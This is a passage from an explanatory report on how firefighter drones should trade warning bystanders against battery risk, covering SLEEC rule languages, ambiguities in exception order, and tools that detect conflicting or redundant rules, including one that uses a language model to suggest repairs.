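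Losing a drone also means missing later calls. Gatlinburg's three drones each fly about 20 missions a month, so if a replacement took two weeks to arrive, the town would be a drone short for about ten calls. Some of these wouldn't matter, and the other two drones could cover others. A fire service with only one drone would miss all ten. Sendai keeps one spare for its two drones.

### Putting numbers on the choice

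Acar and Baydemir argue that a wildfire robot has to decide whether the expected reduction in risk justifies exposing the machine. For a warning, this can be worked out one minute at a time:

*benefit of a minute = chance that someone is there × chance that they understand × extra share who leave because of that minute × risk they escape*

*cost of a minute = extra chance that the drone doesn't get home × harm if it doesn't*

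Take the warehouse drone at 24% charge, enough for the flight home against the wind plus a 10% reserve. Each further minute uses a quarter of the reserve. **Every input below is illustrative, chosen to show how the comparison works.**

The camera has detected a possible person in clear air, so there is a 65% chance that someone is there. There is an 80% chance that they understand the message, and leaving removes a 5% risk of death. In the first minute, the warning persuades 20% of people who would otherwise have stayed. In each later minute, it persuades a third as many as in the one before, because most people who react do so early.

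But a drone that doesn't get home falls and hits someone 2% of the time, and 30% of those people die, which makes 6 deaths per 1,000 falls. Each lost drone also misses ten calls, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance that the drone would have saved a life, which adds 2 deaths per 1,000 falls. Fire adds another 0.5, for a total of 8.5 deaths per 1,000 falls.

| Extra minute | Extra share who leave | Deaths avoided per 1,000 such cases | Extra chance of not getting home | Deaths caused per 1,000 such cases |
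|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 5.2 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 2nd | 6.7% | 1.7 | 4% | 0.34 |
| 3rd | 2.2% | 0.58 | 15% | 1.3 |
| 4th | 0.7% | 0.19 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 5th | 0.2% | 0.06 | 40% | 3.4 |

On these numbers the drone should stay for two minutes and then leave. The benefit shrinks with each minute while the cost grows, so the two cross somewhere, and changing the inputs mostly moves the crossing by a minute or so:

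- If the picture is smoky and shows nobody, the chance that someone is there is 7%. The first minute still avoids 0.56 deaths against 0.09 caused, but the second isn't worth it.
- If staying put carries a 50% risk of death instead of 5%, the drone should stay for three minutes.
- If a crowd is below and a falling drone hits someone half the time, it should leave after one.
- If the drone lands under control when it runs short, the harm might drop from 8.5 to 3 per 1,000, and the third minute becomes worthwhile.

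The least certain input is the share of people who obey the warning. The first minute of warning would be worth giving even if it persuaded only one person in 300 to leave, because the reserve makes the risk to the drone so small. Staying for a third minute would be worthwhile only if about one in 20 of the people who had stayed through two minutes of the same message then left.

The table counts all deaths equally, but many people would hold a fire service more responsible for killing a bystander with its own drone than for failing to warn someone. If a death caused by the falling drone or its fire counts ten times as much, staying for the first minute is still clearly worth it, at 5.2 against 0.7, but staying for the second isn't. The table also leaves out injuries, which would probably raise both the harm prevented and the harm caused.

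### Avoiding the choice

So far the drone has had two options, to hover and warn or to fly home in silence. It usually has others.

The simplest is to **sound the alarm while leaving**. If the message carries 400 metres, a drone flying home at 12 metres per second stays in earshot for 33 seconds, long enough to play Sendai's 21-second message once. Against the headwind in the warehouse example, it covers only 6 metres per second and stays in earshot for 67 seconds, long enough to play the message three times. In a noisy scene where the message carries 200 metres, these times halve. The loudspeaker draws 15 to 30 watts, a small fraction of what the motors use, so the drone can give the first minute of warning, by far the most valuable in the table, with almost no extra energy.

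A drone that broadcasts a warning as it leaves should fly tail first or carry a speaker that can turn, because a fixed forward-facing loudspeaker would point away from the person. Flying backwards may leave its obstacle sensors facing the wrong way. The message also has to make sense when the drone is flying away. "Fire, move away from the building" does, but "follow the drone" could send someone through the smoke. The drone should turn the sound off before it reaches the crew at its landing site.

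The drone could also **land nearby and keep broadcasting**. Suppose that hovering takes 400 watts and the loudspeaker and electronics take 40. The energy used in one minute of hovering would then power ten minutes of warnings from the ground. A drone that landed with 20% of a 40-minute battery left could broadcast for 80 minutes, because it no longer needs charge for the trip home. The Tokyo trial in effect tested this. Broadcasting worked from a rooftop with a clear view, but a low glass wall was enough to block the message. Scores were about half a point lower with the drone on the ground and the listeners on the roof than with the positions reversed.

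A landed drone loses most of its view, so the pilot may not see whether the person has moved. The fire may also reach the drone before anyone collects it. An operator who knows where emergencies are likely, such as at a chemical plant or a campsite, could put rally points on open rooftops within earshot of those places.

The pilot would have to launch a second drone about three minutes before the first one leaves for it to take over in time, which means launching when the first has roughly 32% charge instead of 24%. Sendai's system takes 69 seconds to get a drone off its dock, and the flight to the warehouse takes another 111 seconds with a tailwind. A faster dock like those in Sterling Heights would save almost a minute.

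Finally, the drone could **leave a radio behind**. Some experts in the *Aerial Remote Triage System* survey proposed that drones carry walkie-talkies or mobile phones so that injured people could talk to rescuers. A dispatcher could then keep talking to the person after the drone had left, and would learn whether they had understood. But a 300-gram radio dropped from 10 metres lands with 29 joules of energy, almost twice the stricter FAA figure, so the drone would have to lower it on a line or release it low and to one side.

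That leaves a narrower set of cases in which the drone has to choose between staying and flying home. It may be the only drone available, with nowhere safe to land, and the person may need more than one short message. The clearest example is someone finding their way out through shifting smoke. The fifth minute of directions could matter as much to them as the first, so the assumption that each minute is worth less than the last no longer holds. A longer stay could then be justified, provided the pilot can see the person and knows how much charge is left.

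## How can the priority be written as a rule?

Comparing the value of each minute of warning with the risk to the drone gives an operator numbers, but the drone's software needs an instruction that the people responsible for the drone can read and agree on before take-off. For the firefighter drone, the York team writes these instructions as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which have the form "when X then Y unless Z". The "unless" part is a *defeater*, which cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require.

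### From principles to rules

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for turning broad principles into rules that a machine can follow. The method starts with seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including helping people and not harming them, and adds principles from law, professional codes and custom. Each principle is then translated into something the machine can act on. The paper's example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. Respecting the user's autonomy partly means following instructions. Since the robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, a first draft of the rule is that it opens the curtains when the user asks.

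Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, carers and users then look for harm the draft rule could do. Opening the curtains might let someone outside see the user undressed, so the group adds an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The refusal might upset the user, so they add another exception that if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains. The group notes how each change affects autonomy, privacy and psychological health, and stops when another round would add nothing useful. Townsend and colleagues don't expect the list of exceptions ever to be complete.

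For the drone, preventing harm leads to two draft rules that can conflict. One tells it to return home when its battery is critical, and the other tells it to use its loudspeaker to warn people near a fire. Working through the drafts can also reveal that the drone lacks a capability it needs. For example, a drone with only a siren can't tell people which way to walk. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) recommend adding or removing capabilities until they fit the rules, and abandoning the machine if that proves impossible.

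To try out their language, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering. Working first alone and then together, the experts wrote 13 rules for the firefighter drone, and the York team added four of its own. Only eight of the 17 rules matched what the modelled drone could do, partly because the team had encouraged the experts to imagine extra functions. The rules also leave open what the drone should do once it has sounded the alarm, which a firefighter might well have asked about. None of the five experts had a listed background in firefighting, although Townsend and colleagues recommend involving people who know the work.

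### The language

In the York language, the writer first names what the drone can sense and do, and then uses those names in the rules. *Events* happen at a single moment, and their names start with a capital letter, such as *BatteryCritical*, *CameraStart*, *SoundAlarm* and *GoHome*. *Measures* are values the drone can read whenever it needs them. For example, *personNearby* is true or false, *temperature* is a number, and *windSpeed* is light, moderate or strong. Names entirely in capitals, such as *MAX_TEMP*, stand for settings that someone chooses for a particular drone.

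Every rule starts with an event, and may add a condition. "Within" sets a deadline for the response, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the drone misses it:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

If the loudspeaker is broken, this drone has to go home after two seconds. A rule can also forbid an action, but only for a limited time, because a permanent ban would disable the function. For example, "Not GoHome within 5 minutes" means the drone may not go home for the next five minutes.

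A rule can have several "unless" clauses. If the conditions of more than one are true, the last of those clauses applies. If that clause has no response of its own, it cancels the rule, and the drone may do anything its other rules allow.

The experts mostly found the language intuitive, but they had to give exact times instead of phrases like "in a few minutes", and they couldn't put two events in one response. One of their rules works around the second limit by defining a single combined event, *InformBystanderAndSprayWater*. An operator who wants the drone to broadcast a warning while it flies home, which uses the least energy of the options in the energy budget, would also need to define a combined event.

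### Rule 4 and the order of exceptions

Rule 4 is one of the York team's own examples:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

The drone normally sounds its alarm when the camera starts. If someone is nearby, it flies home instead, because sounding a siren next to a person would be antisocial. The rule no longer applies above 35 °C. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat temperatures that high as a sign of fire, which they consider more important than a bystander's privacy, so the drone may film freely.

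The Gran Sasso researchers later implemented the rule as software that runs alongside the drone. Its result differs from the earlier version's in one of the four possible cases.

| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | York version | Gran Sasso code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound alarm |

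The difference comes from how the clauses are grouped. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, read each "unless" as an exception to the one before it, so the temperature only matters if someone is nearby. The other grouping, which they mention in a footnote, gives York's result. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, write that the last clause takes priority, but their code follows Troquard and colleagues' reading and checks the temperature only after finding a person.

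The curtain rule wouldn't have revealed this, because the robot opens the curtains on either reading if the user is dressed and highly distressed. The reading does matter for the drone. Suppose the camera starts over a hot, smoky warehouse and the software misses someone on the ground. The Gran Sasso drone sounds its alarm, so the person gets a warning by accident, but the York drone can stay silent.

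One way to avoid the problem is to drop "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) rewrites the curtain rule as a chain of "if", "then" and "else", which fixes the order in which the software checks the conditions. Getir Yaman and colleagues also considered this form, but the lawyers, ethicists and other specialists who helped design their language strongly preferred "unless" because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. A sensible compromise is to write the rule with "unless" and attach a table like the one above, so that the people writing it can check every case.

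### Rule 13

Rule 13, from the set the experts worked on, deals directly with the choice over the warehouse:

```
when BatteryCritical then GoHome
unless personNearby and temperature > MAX_TEMP
then SoundAlarm
```

It has only one "unless" clause, so both readings give the same result. The first row of its truth table covers four combinations.

| Battery becomes critical | Person nearby | Above MAX_TEMP | Rule 13 requires |
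|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing |
| Yes | No | No | Go home |
| Yes | No | Yes | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | No | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Sound alarm |

The drone therefore delays its return only when it detects both a person and dangerous heat. This order of priority is reasonable and the rule is quick to read, but it leaves out much of what the drone would have to do.

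The most serious gap is what happens after the alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule first as sounding the alarm instead of going home, and then as sounding it before going home. Under the language's formal definition, when the rule requires an alarm, the drone can't go home until it has sounded one. Afterwards it may go home, but nothing in Rule 13 makes it do so, because the rule isn't triggered again until the battery next becomes critical.

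On a real drone, the autopilot would probably end the flight instead. If the software cancelled PX4's automatic return at the critical level to follow Rule 13, PX4 would begin a forced landing less than a minute later under the recommended settings. The drone could then land beside the person it had just warned.

Rule 13 also sets no deadline for the alarm. A drone that hovered in silence until its battery ran out wouldn't break the rule, because the alarm could in theory still come. The rule sets no minimum length either, and because *SoundAlarm* happens at a single moment, half a second of siren would be enough. The definitions include a setting for how soon the alarm must sound, *ALARM_DEADLINE*, but neither Rule 4 nor Rule 13 uses it. The York team set it to 3 seconds for its checks. The Gran Sasso code, published in GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, sets it to 30 without giving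 a unit.

The drone checks for a person and reads the temperature only once, when the battery becomes critical. If someone runs out of the building two seconds later, Rule 13 still requires the drone to go home.

### One alarm for three messages

The rules treat *SoundAlarm* in opposite ways because it serves as a low-battery signal, a filming notice and a fire warning. Two of the York team's sample rules sound it when the camera starts and someone is nearby, so that the person knows about the recording. Rule 4 has the same trigger but sounds the alarm only if nobody is nearby, which would not work as a filming notice.

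Rule 4 sends the drone away so that it doesn't sound an alarm near a person, while Rule 13 requires an alarm because a person is near. Both make sense, but for different messages, since a low-battery signal is no use to bystanders and may startle them, while a fire warning is worth the noise. The Gran Sasso scenario describes an alarm near bystanders as a possible social disturbance, and it includes Rule 4 but not Rule 13. Its drone has no rule requiring it to warn anyone when the battery becomes critical.

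The solution is to give each message its own name, for example *LowBatteryTone*, *RecordingNotice* and *FireWarning*. A rule about noise could then ban the tone near people without also banning the warning. Troquard and colleagues made a similar correction to the curtain rule, where "tells" meant "asks" for the user and "says" for the robot. They leave whoever writes or formalises a rule to catch such ambiguities. The Gran Sasso code already distinguishes an alarm that is ringing from a duty to sound one, but it doesn't distinguish a fire warning from a notice about filming.

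### "Person nearby" and "above 35 °C"

Both of Rule 13's conditions can fail in ordinary situations. *personNearby* doesn't specify a distance, so a firefighter five metres below the rotors and a worker 150 metres away could both make it true, even though a siren would deafen the firefighter and barely reach the worker. It also has no value for "not sure", so if the software misses a person in smoke, the rule treats the area as empty.

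Assadi and Inverardi replace such yes-or-no conditions with grades between 0 and 1. In their curtain example, one sock counts 0.12 towards being dressed and a hat 0.11. The total of 0.23 is below the user's threshold of 0.8, so the robot treats the user as undressed. A drone could grade distance in the same way. Suppose that anyone within 20 metres counts as fully near and anyone beyond 100 metres as not near at all. In between,

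*nearness = (100 − distance in metres) ÷ 80*

so someone 40 metres away gets 0.75.

Grading works for distance because "near" is a matter of degree. But a person is either there or not, and the drone is uncertain which. Assadi and Inverardi deliberately use grades of *possibility* instead of probabilities. Among garments of the same kind, they count only the highest grade, because a second pair of socks adds nothing to how dressed someone is. A second glimpse of a figure in the smoke, however, should make the drone more confident. If two independent sightings each have a 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 75%, but taking the highest grade would leave it at 50%. The drone should therefore grade distance but estimate the probability that a person is there.

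The temperature limit can make a drone respond to a fire that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Rule 4 uses 35 °C, and Rule 13 does not give a value for *MAX_TEMP*. If an operator also set it to 35, then on a 36 °C afternoon a drone with a critical battery and a crew member nearby would sound a fire alarm instead of going home, even with no fire nearby. Under Rule 4, the same weather would let it film bystanders without restriction. The York measure is air temperature, so on a cold night a drone hovering upwind of a burning warehouse might read 5 °C while its thermal camera shows flames.

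Raising the temperature limit would prevent false alarms in hot weather, but the drone would then miss more fires. One of the experts' other rules works better because it requires a confirmed fire as well as a temperature above 60 °C. However, that rule would never apply in the Gran Sasso model, where the temperature only ranges from −5 to 50 °C.

### A better rule

**The following rule is an illustration that nobody has tested on a drone.** It keeps Rule 13's basic priority but starts earlier, sets deadlines and ends with the drone flying home.

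```
when ReturnDue then GoHome within 5 seconds
unless personBelow > unlikely and fireNear
  then WarnThenGoHome within 5 seconds
unless spareCharge < 4
  then GoHome within 5 seconds
```

The names need definitions that a fire service and its software supplier both accept:

- *ReturnDue* happens when the charge falls to what the flight home needs plus a 10% reserve. For the warehouse drone flying against the wind, that is 24%.
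- *personBelow* is unlikely, possible or likely. If smoke blocks the view, it stays at "possible" even when the software detects nobody.
- *fireNear* is true if the thermal camera shows a fire close to where people are or could be, or if the pilot has confirmed one. The air temperature alone isn't enough.
- *WarnThenGoHome* means that the drone moves to about 100 metres from the person, or from where someone might be, faces that spot, plays a spoken fire warning for one minute and flies home.
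- *spareCharge* is the percentage left over after allowing for the flight home.

The warning, including the time to get into position, takes about 75 seconds and uses roughly 3% of the charge. The drone would leave at about 21% and land with about 7%. The last clause protects the drone if the battery estimate suddenly drops, and it comes last so that it overrides the warning. Because this clause has the same response as the first line, the York and Gran Sasso readings give the same result in every case.

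The rule still has weaknesses. Its conditions are checked only once, so someone who appears after the drone has turned for home would need a separate rule. *WarnThenGoHome* also packs several steps into one event, which hides them from any tool that checks the rules. Splitting it into one rule that starts the warning and another that sends the drone home afterwards would expose those steps, but the two rules can conflict if the software signals *ReturnDue* again during the warning. One rule would then require a new warning before the flight home, while the other would require the flight home first.

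### Rankings and weighted costs

An operator could instead rank everything the drone should protect, for example with people first, the drone second and quiet third. PX4's list of failsafes from mildest to most severe is a simple ranking of this kind. A ranking is short and easy to check, but the top item always takes priority, so even a 1% chance that someone is below would outweigh the near-certain loss of the drone. A ranking also can't settle the main conflict, between warning people and flying home, because a drone that stays to warn people may fall and kill someone.

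Townsend and colleagues deliberately don't rank their principles, because what matters most depends on the situation. In the curtain rule, privacy comes before the user's wishes until the user becomes highly distressed. A chain of "unless" clauses also ranks principles, but only for one situation at a time.

Weighted penalties are more flexible. The software would give each outcome a penalty and choose the action with the lowest expected total, as in the minute-by-minute comparison for the warehouse, so it could treat a slim chance that someone is there differently from a strong one. But someone has to decide how many frightened bystanders equal one lost drone, and how many lost drones equal a life. Townsend and colleagues argue that people can reasonably judge one reason to be more important than another without putting both on a single scale. A fire chief could also find it hard to predict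 how changing one penalty would affect the drone's behaviour at a fire.

Some rules may need to have no exceptions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues accept in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that a machine may sometimes have to break a rule, for example by driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. But they also note that German law at the time didn't allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A fire service could use the same reasoning to ban drones from hovering directly above people, with no exceptions.

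Comparing weighted losses is probably most useful before the flight. The one-minute warning in the draft rule comes from such a comparison, in which the first minute of warning was worth giving under almost any assumption. Once the operator has settled on that number, the drone only has to follow the rule.

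## How are contradictions between rules found and settled?

A fire service will need several rules for its drone, and two rules that each look sensible can together leave the drone with nothing it is allowed to do. The clash may appear only when events happen in a particular order or within a few seconds of each other, so people reading the rules can easily miss it. Researchers have written programs that search for such clashes before the drone flies.

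The method that Getir Yaman and colleagues developed compares two rules at a time. Their main example uses this pair:

```
Rule 3: when SoundAlarm
        then not GoHome within 5 minutes

Rule A: when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
        then GoHome within 1 minute
```

Rule 3 keeps the siren away from the teleoperators, and Rule A applies only when the air is cool enough to suggest no fire is nearby.

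### Running two rules side by side

The York software turns each rule into a *process*, a description of the events that can happen next at any moment. It writes the processes in tock-CSP, a notation for systems that run in parallel. An event called *tock* stands for one second passing.

Each process waits for its rule's trigger and restricts nothing until then. If the rule's condition is true when the trigger occurs, the process limits what can happen until the drone has met the requirement, then goes back to waiting. Rule A's process allows up to 60 tocks, then blocks any more until *GoHome* happens. Rule 3's process blocks *GoHome* for 300 tocks.

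The software then runs both processes together. If both rules mention an event, it can happen only when both processes permit it. If only one rule mentions it, only that rule's process has to permit it. Time can pass only when both processes permit a tock. A third process supplies the sensor readings, so both rules work with the same temperature.

A model checker, a program that automatically searches all the possible behaviours, then looks for a *deadlock*, a state in which nothing can happen, not even a tock. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that led there, called a *counterexample*. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes an editor that runs these checks on the rules people write in it.

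### An alarm 13 seconds after the battery warning

For Rules A and 3, the model checker returned this sequence:

| Second | What happens | Rule A | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The battery becomes critical at 20 °C | Go home by second 60 | Not yet active |
| 13 | The alarm sounds | 47 seconds left | Don't go home before second 313 |
| 60 | Nothing can happen | Go home now | 253 seconds of the ban left |

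The exact figure of 13 seconds doesn't matter. The drone reaches the same dead end if the alarm sounds at any time in the minute after the battery event and the drone hasn't left yet. It could have avoided this by leaving earlier or staying silent, but the rules didn't require it to do either, which is enough for the York method to report a conflict.

If the alarm sounds in the four minutes before the battery becomes critical, the drone cannot obey both rules, because Rule 3's ban lasts 300 seconds and Rule A allows only 60.

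At second 60, a real drone's software would break one of the rules, and which one might depend on how a programmer happened to order the code. Breaking Rule 3 would be much safer. If the critical level is 7% of a 40-minute battery, the drone has 2.8 minutes of flight left, so it would run out of power about halfway through the ban.

### When only time can pass

Two rules can also block each other without stopping the clock. Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate this with Rules C and D, which both apply when the battery becomes critical but have opposite priorities:

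| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | Rule C requires | Rule D requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Start camera | Start camera |
| Yes | No | Go home | Sound alarm |
| No | Yes | Sound alarm | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Sound alarm | Go home |

In the model checker's counterexample, a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 °C. In the York translation, a rule that is waiting for one response blocks the other responses it mentions. Rule C therefore waits for the drone to go home and blocks the alarm, while Rule D waits for the alarm and blocks the flight home. Neither rule has a deadline, so the drone hovers until its battery is empty.

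A search for ordinary deadlocks would miss this because a tock is always possible. The York team therefore added a second check for *timed deadlocks*, which are states after which only time can pass.

Rules C and D conflict because the York method translates a response as "do this and none of the alternatives first". Otherwise, the drone could satisfy both rules by sounding the alarm and then going home. The translation is reasonable for rules about whether to stay or leave, but a drone that is meant to do both needs a rule that explicitly allows it.

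### Seventeen rules from experts

The software also looks for *redundant* rules, which add nothing because another rule is at least as strict. For example, one of the York team's sample rules requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds, so a drone that obeys the second always obeys the first. Redundancy does no harm at first, but it can cause a conflict later if someone changes one rule and forgets the other.

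Getir Yaman and colleagues ran both checks on all 17 firefighter rules, some from the five experts and the rest their own. The software reported eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant ones, together more than a fifth of the 136 possible pairs. In a session of about two hours, the experts confirmed that every problem was real.

The drone can do only a few things, so several experts had written similar rules, which caused many of the redundancies. The group removed five redundant rules and two more to resolve conflicts. It also split one rule, merged others, reorganised some exceptions and made the names consistent, leaving nine rules.

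The software skips any pair of rules with no events in common, so it could miss a contradiction if one expert writes *GoHome* and another writes *ReturnToBase*. Inconsistent names also caused problems in the team's second case study, a dressing robot. All three conflicts among its 21 rules arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for what the robot can do.

### Narrowing Rule 3

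The experts also changed Rule 3 so that it applies only when the battery is charged:

```
when SoundAlarm and batteryCharged
then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

Rule A was a separate example, not one of the 17 rules, but the change also resolves its conflict with Rule 3. At second 13 the battery is already critical, so *batteryCharged* should be false. Rule 3 then doesn't apply, and the drone can go home before second 60.

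But the software treats *BatteryCritical* and *batteryCharged* as unrelated, so it would still find the 13-second deadlock, this time with *batteryCharged* set to true. Someone has to add the assumption that a critical battery isn't charged.

Even with that assumption, the rules clash if the events happen in the other order. Suppose the alarm sounds while the battery is charged, and the battery becomes critical two minutes later. Rule 3 forbids the flight home for another three minutes, but Rule A requires it within one. The drone checks *batteryCharged* only when the alarm sounds, so the ban continues. A stricter definition of "charged" would prevent this clash. Five minutes of flight uses 12.5% of a 40-minute battery, so with a critical level of 7%, *batteryCharged* should mean at least about 20%.

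A repair that Calinescu and colleagues propose for a home-care robot has a similar weakness. The robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If it finds someone on the floor who refuses help, it must not call for the next four minutes. The repair shortens this ban to one minute, which works if the fall comes first. But if the smoke alarm sounds first and the robot finds the person 90 seconds later, before it has called, the call is due 120 seconds after the alarm and the ban lasts until 150 seconds. Rule writers should run the check again after every repair, even one that clearly fixes the reported example.

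### How long the checks take

Getir Yaman and colleagues measured running times only for the dressing robot, because it had more rules than the drone. They checked sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules on a large server, then repeated the checks with all deadlines two, four and eight times as long. Each time below is for the slowest set and includes both the conflict and redundancy checks.

| Deadlines | Slowest set of rules |
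|---|---|
| As written | 38 minutes |
| Twice as long | 92 minutes |
| Four times as long | 5.3 hours |
| Eight times as long | The 21-rule set did not finish within 6 hours |

The software doesn't have to check every pair of rules, because most pairs have no events in common. The 21 dressing rules form 210 pairs, but only 49 needed checking. Conflict checking took roughly twice as long for twice as many pairs, while redundancy checking time grew exponentially.

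Long deadlines slow the check because the model moves one second at a time and the sensor readings can differ at every step. The drone's rules could be slow to check even though there are fewer of them, since Rule 3 alone covers 300 seconds. The York team suggests using a longer step when the deadlines allow it. For Rules A and 3, a one-minute step would reduce the ban from 300 steps to five and still reveal the clash, though it wouldn't show that the alarm came at second 13. An overnight check is acceptable before a drone enters service, but it would be less practical during a meeting where people want to try several repairs.

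### Checking all the rules at once

Three rules can contradict each other even if every pair is fine. As an illustration, suppose the drone has to follow these rules when its battery becomes critical:

- Start the camera before sounding the alarm, so that there is a record of who was there.
- Sound the alarm before going home, so that people get a warning.
- Go home before starting the camera, to protect bystanders' privacy.

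The drone can obey any two of the three rules by doing things in the right order, but obeying all three would require a circular order, which is impossible. Checking the rules in pairs would miss this conflict. Running all three processes together would expose it, but the York team avoids checking whole sets because the number of combinations could become too large. The experts in its study also preferred to look at one pair at a time.

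Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check the whole set differently, using a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC that turns the rules into logical formulas about events and when they happen. A solver then looks for a history in which a rule applies but other rules block its response. If it finds one, the tool shows the history and highlights the clauses responsible. Otherwise, it proves that no such history exists.

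The tool was tested on nine systems with 233 rules in total, including a drone that looks for tree diseases. It found 20 conflicts, each involving two or three rules, and eight redundancies. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop. The conflicts usually depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 sensor readings, so they would have been hard to find by hand. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper but had no part in developing the tool.

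These times aren't directly comparable with York's, because the two methods define a conflict differently. LEGOS-SLEEC would report the clash between Rules A and 3. But it lets events happen at the same moment, so by its definitions a drone could obey both Rules C and D by sounding the alarm as it starts for home. It also misses what Feng and colleagues call *transitive* conflicts, in which no other rule directly blocks the response. A fire service with a few dozen rules could sensibly use both tools, starting with LEGOS-SLEEC because it is much faster.

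*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that explains the problems more clearly. For one conflict, it cut the readings shown from 15 to the three that mattered. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each tried the old and new versions on different problems. All four were faster with the new one, resolving conflicts in 43% less time on average, partly because the new editor also completes words automatically.

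### Ordinary logic

Troquard and colleagues use a simpler translation, which turns each rule into a set of "if–then" statements. Rule 13, for example, becomes:

*battery critical and not (person nearby and hot) → go home*

*battery critical and person nearby and hot → sound alarm*

Standard, freely available solvers can then work out what the drone has to do in a given situation. The translation stays manageable because its size grows at most with the square of the rule's length. But Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules requires a particular action is coNP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They demonstrate the approach on the curtain-opening robot and a post-office queue, but report no timings or user study.

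The main drawback for the drone is that this logic doesn't represent time. Without their time limits, Rule A requires the drone to fly home once its battery is critical, and Rule 3 forbids it to fly home after an alarm. A solver would report a contradiction even if the alarm had sounded an hour earlier. The translation also treats "must go home" and "must not go home" as separate facts, so someone has to add that they can't both be true. The logic works better for rules that depend only on the current situation, like Rule 13, than for rules about what happened a few minutes ago.

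### Repairs suggested by a language model

The York experts wanted the software to explain what had caused each conflict. A model checker outputs only a list of events, which can include hundreds of tocks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) pass that list to a large language model, along with the rules, their formal translation and a description of the machine. The language model describes the conflict in plain words and suggests two repairs.

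They tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to fix four planted problems in one set of rules with the language model's help, and then did the same for another set without it.

| Rules | Help from language model | Problems fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes |
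| Home-care robot | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out of time |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out of time |

The average time per repair was 63% lower with the language model. Both groups had already practised when they worked without it, which makes the difference more convincing, although they may also have been tired. With only two groups, the exact percentage means little. Participants also reported syntax errors in some suggestions, and newer models would probably make fewer of them.

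A repair can pass the check and still be bad. Deleting Rule 3 would end its clash with Rule A, whether or not the crew at the landing site minds the siren. A language model can suggest that repair in seconds, but the people responsible for the drone have to decide whether to accept it.

### Consistent rules can still be wrong

A drone whose only rule is to fly home silently whenever its battery is critical would pass every conflict check but never warn anyone. In a less obvious example from Calinescu and colleagues, a home-care robot calls for help when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree to the call. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot wouldn't call for help.

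LEGOS-SLEEC can find mistakes like these if someone first describes what the machine must be able to do and what it must never do. The tool labels the rules *over-restrictive* if they prevent something the machine has to do, and *insufficient* if they allow something it should never do. In Feng and colleagues' nine systems, it found 38 confirmed gaps where the rules were insufficient, almost twice the number of conflicts. The tree-disease drone had five gaps and three conflicts. Of the repairs, 60% added a rule and only 10% removed one.

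For the firefighter drone, a fire service could describe the unwanted outcome as "the battery becomes critical, a person is near a fire and no alarm sounds". Rule A and the narrowed Rule 3 would fail this test, because neither ever requires an alarm. The tool can only test for outcomes that someone has thought to describe, so firefighters should help write the list. Overly general descriptions also led the tool to report six more gaps that were not real problems.

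### Deciding which rule gives way

Some conflicts are mistakes in wording that the writers can fix as soon as they see them. Others reflect a disagreement about what matters most. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one in which a rule that protects a person's privacy stops a robot from notifying their caregiver. Software can find when the two rules clash, but it can't determine whether privacy or safety should come first. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem and call for better ways for the people involved to negotiate priorities and to know when they have finished.

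It helps to ask what each rule is for. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two purposes for Rule 3. The original version keeps the siren away from the teleoperators, while the narrowed version is meant to let people hear the alarm for long enough. If the purpose is to warn people for long enough, five minutes is probably too much, since most people who respond are likely to do so in the first minute or two. If the purpose is to protect the teleoperators from noise, the drone could switch off the siren before it reaches them instead of staying away, and the fire service could delete Rule 3.

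## How is a drone tested against its rules?

A drone can break its rules even if the rules never contradict each other. Its designers may have overlooked a sequence of events, or a pilot may flip the wrong switch. Researchers look for such failures by checking the design on a computer, checking the rules while the software runs, and flying the drone, usually in simulation first.

### Checking the design

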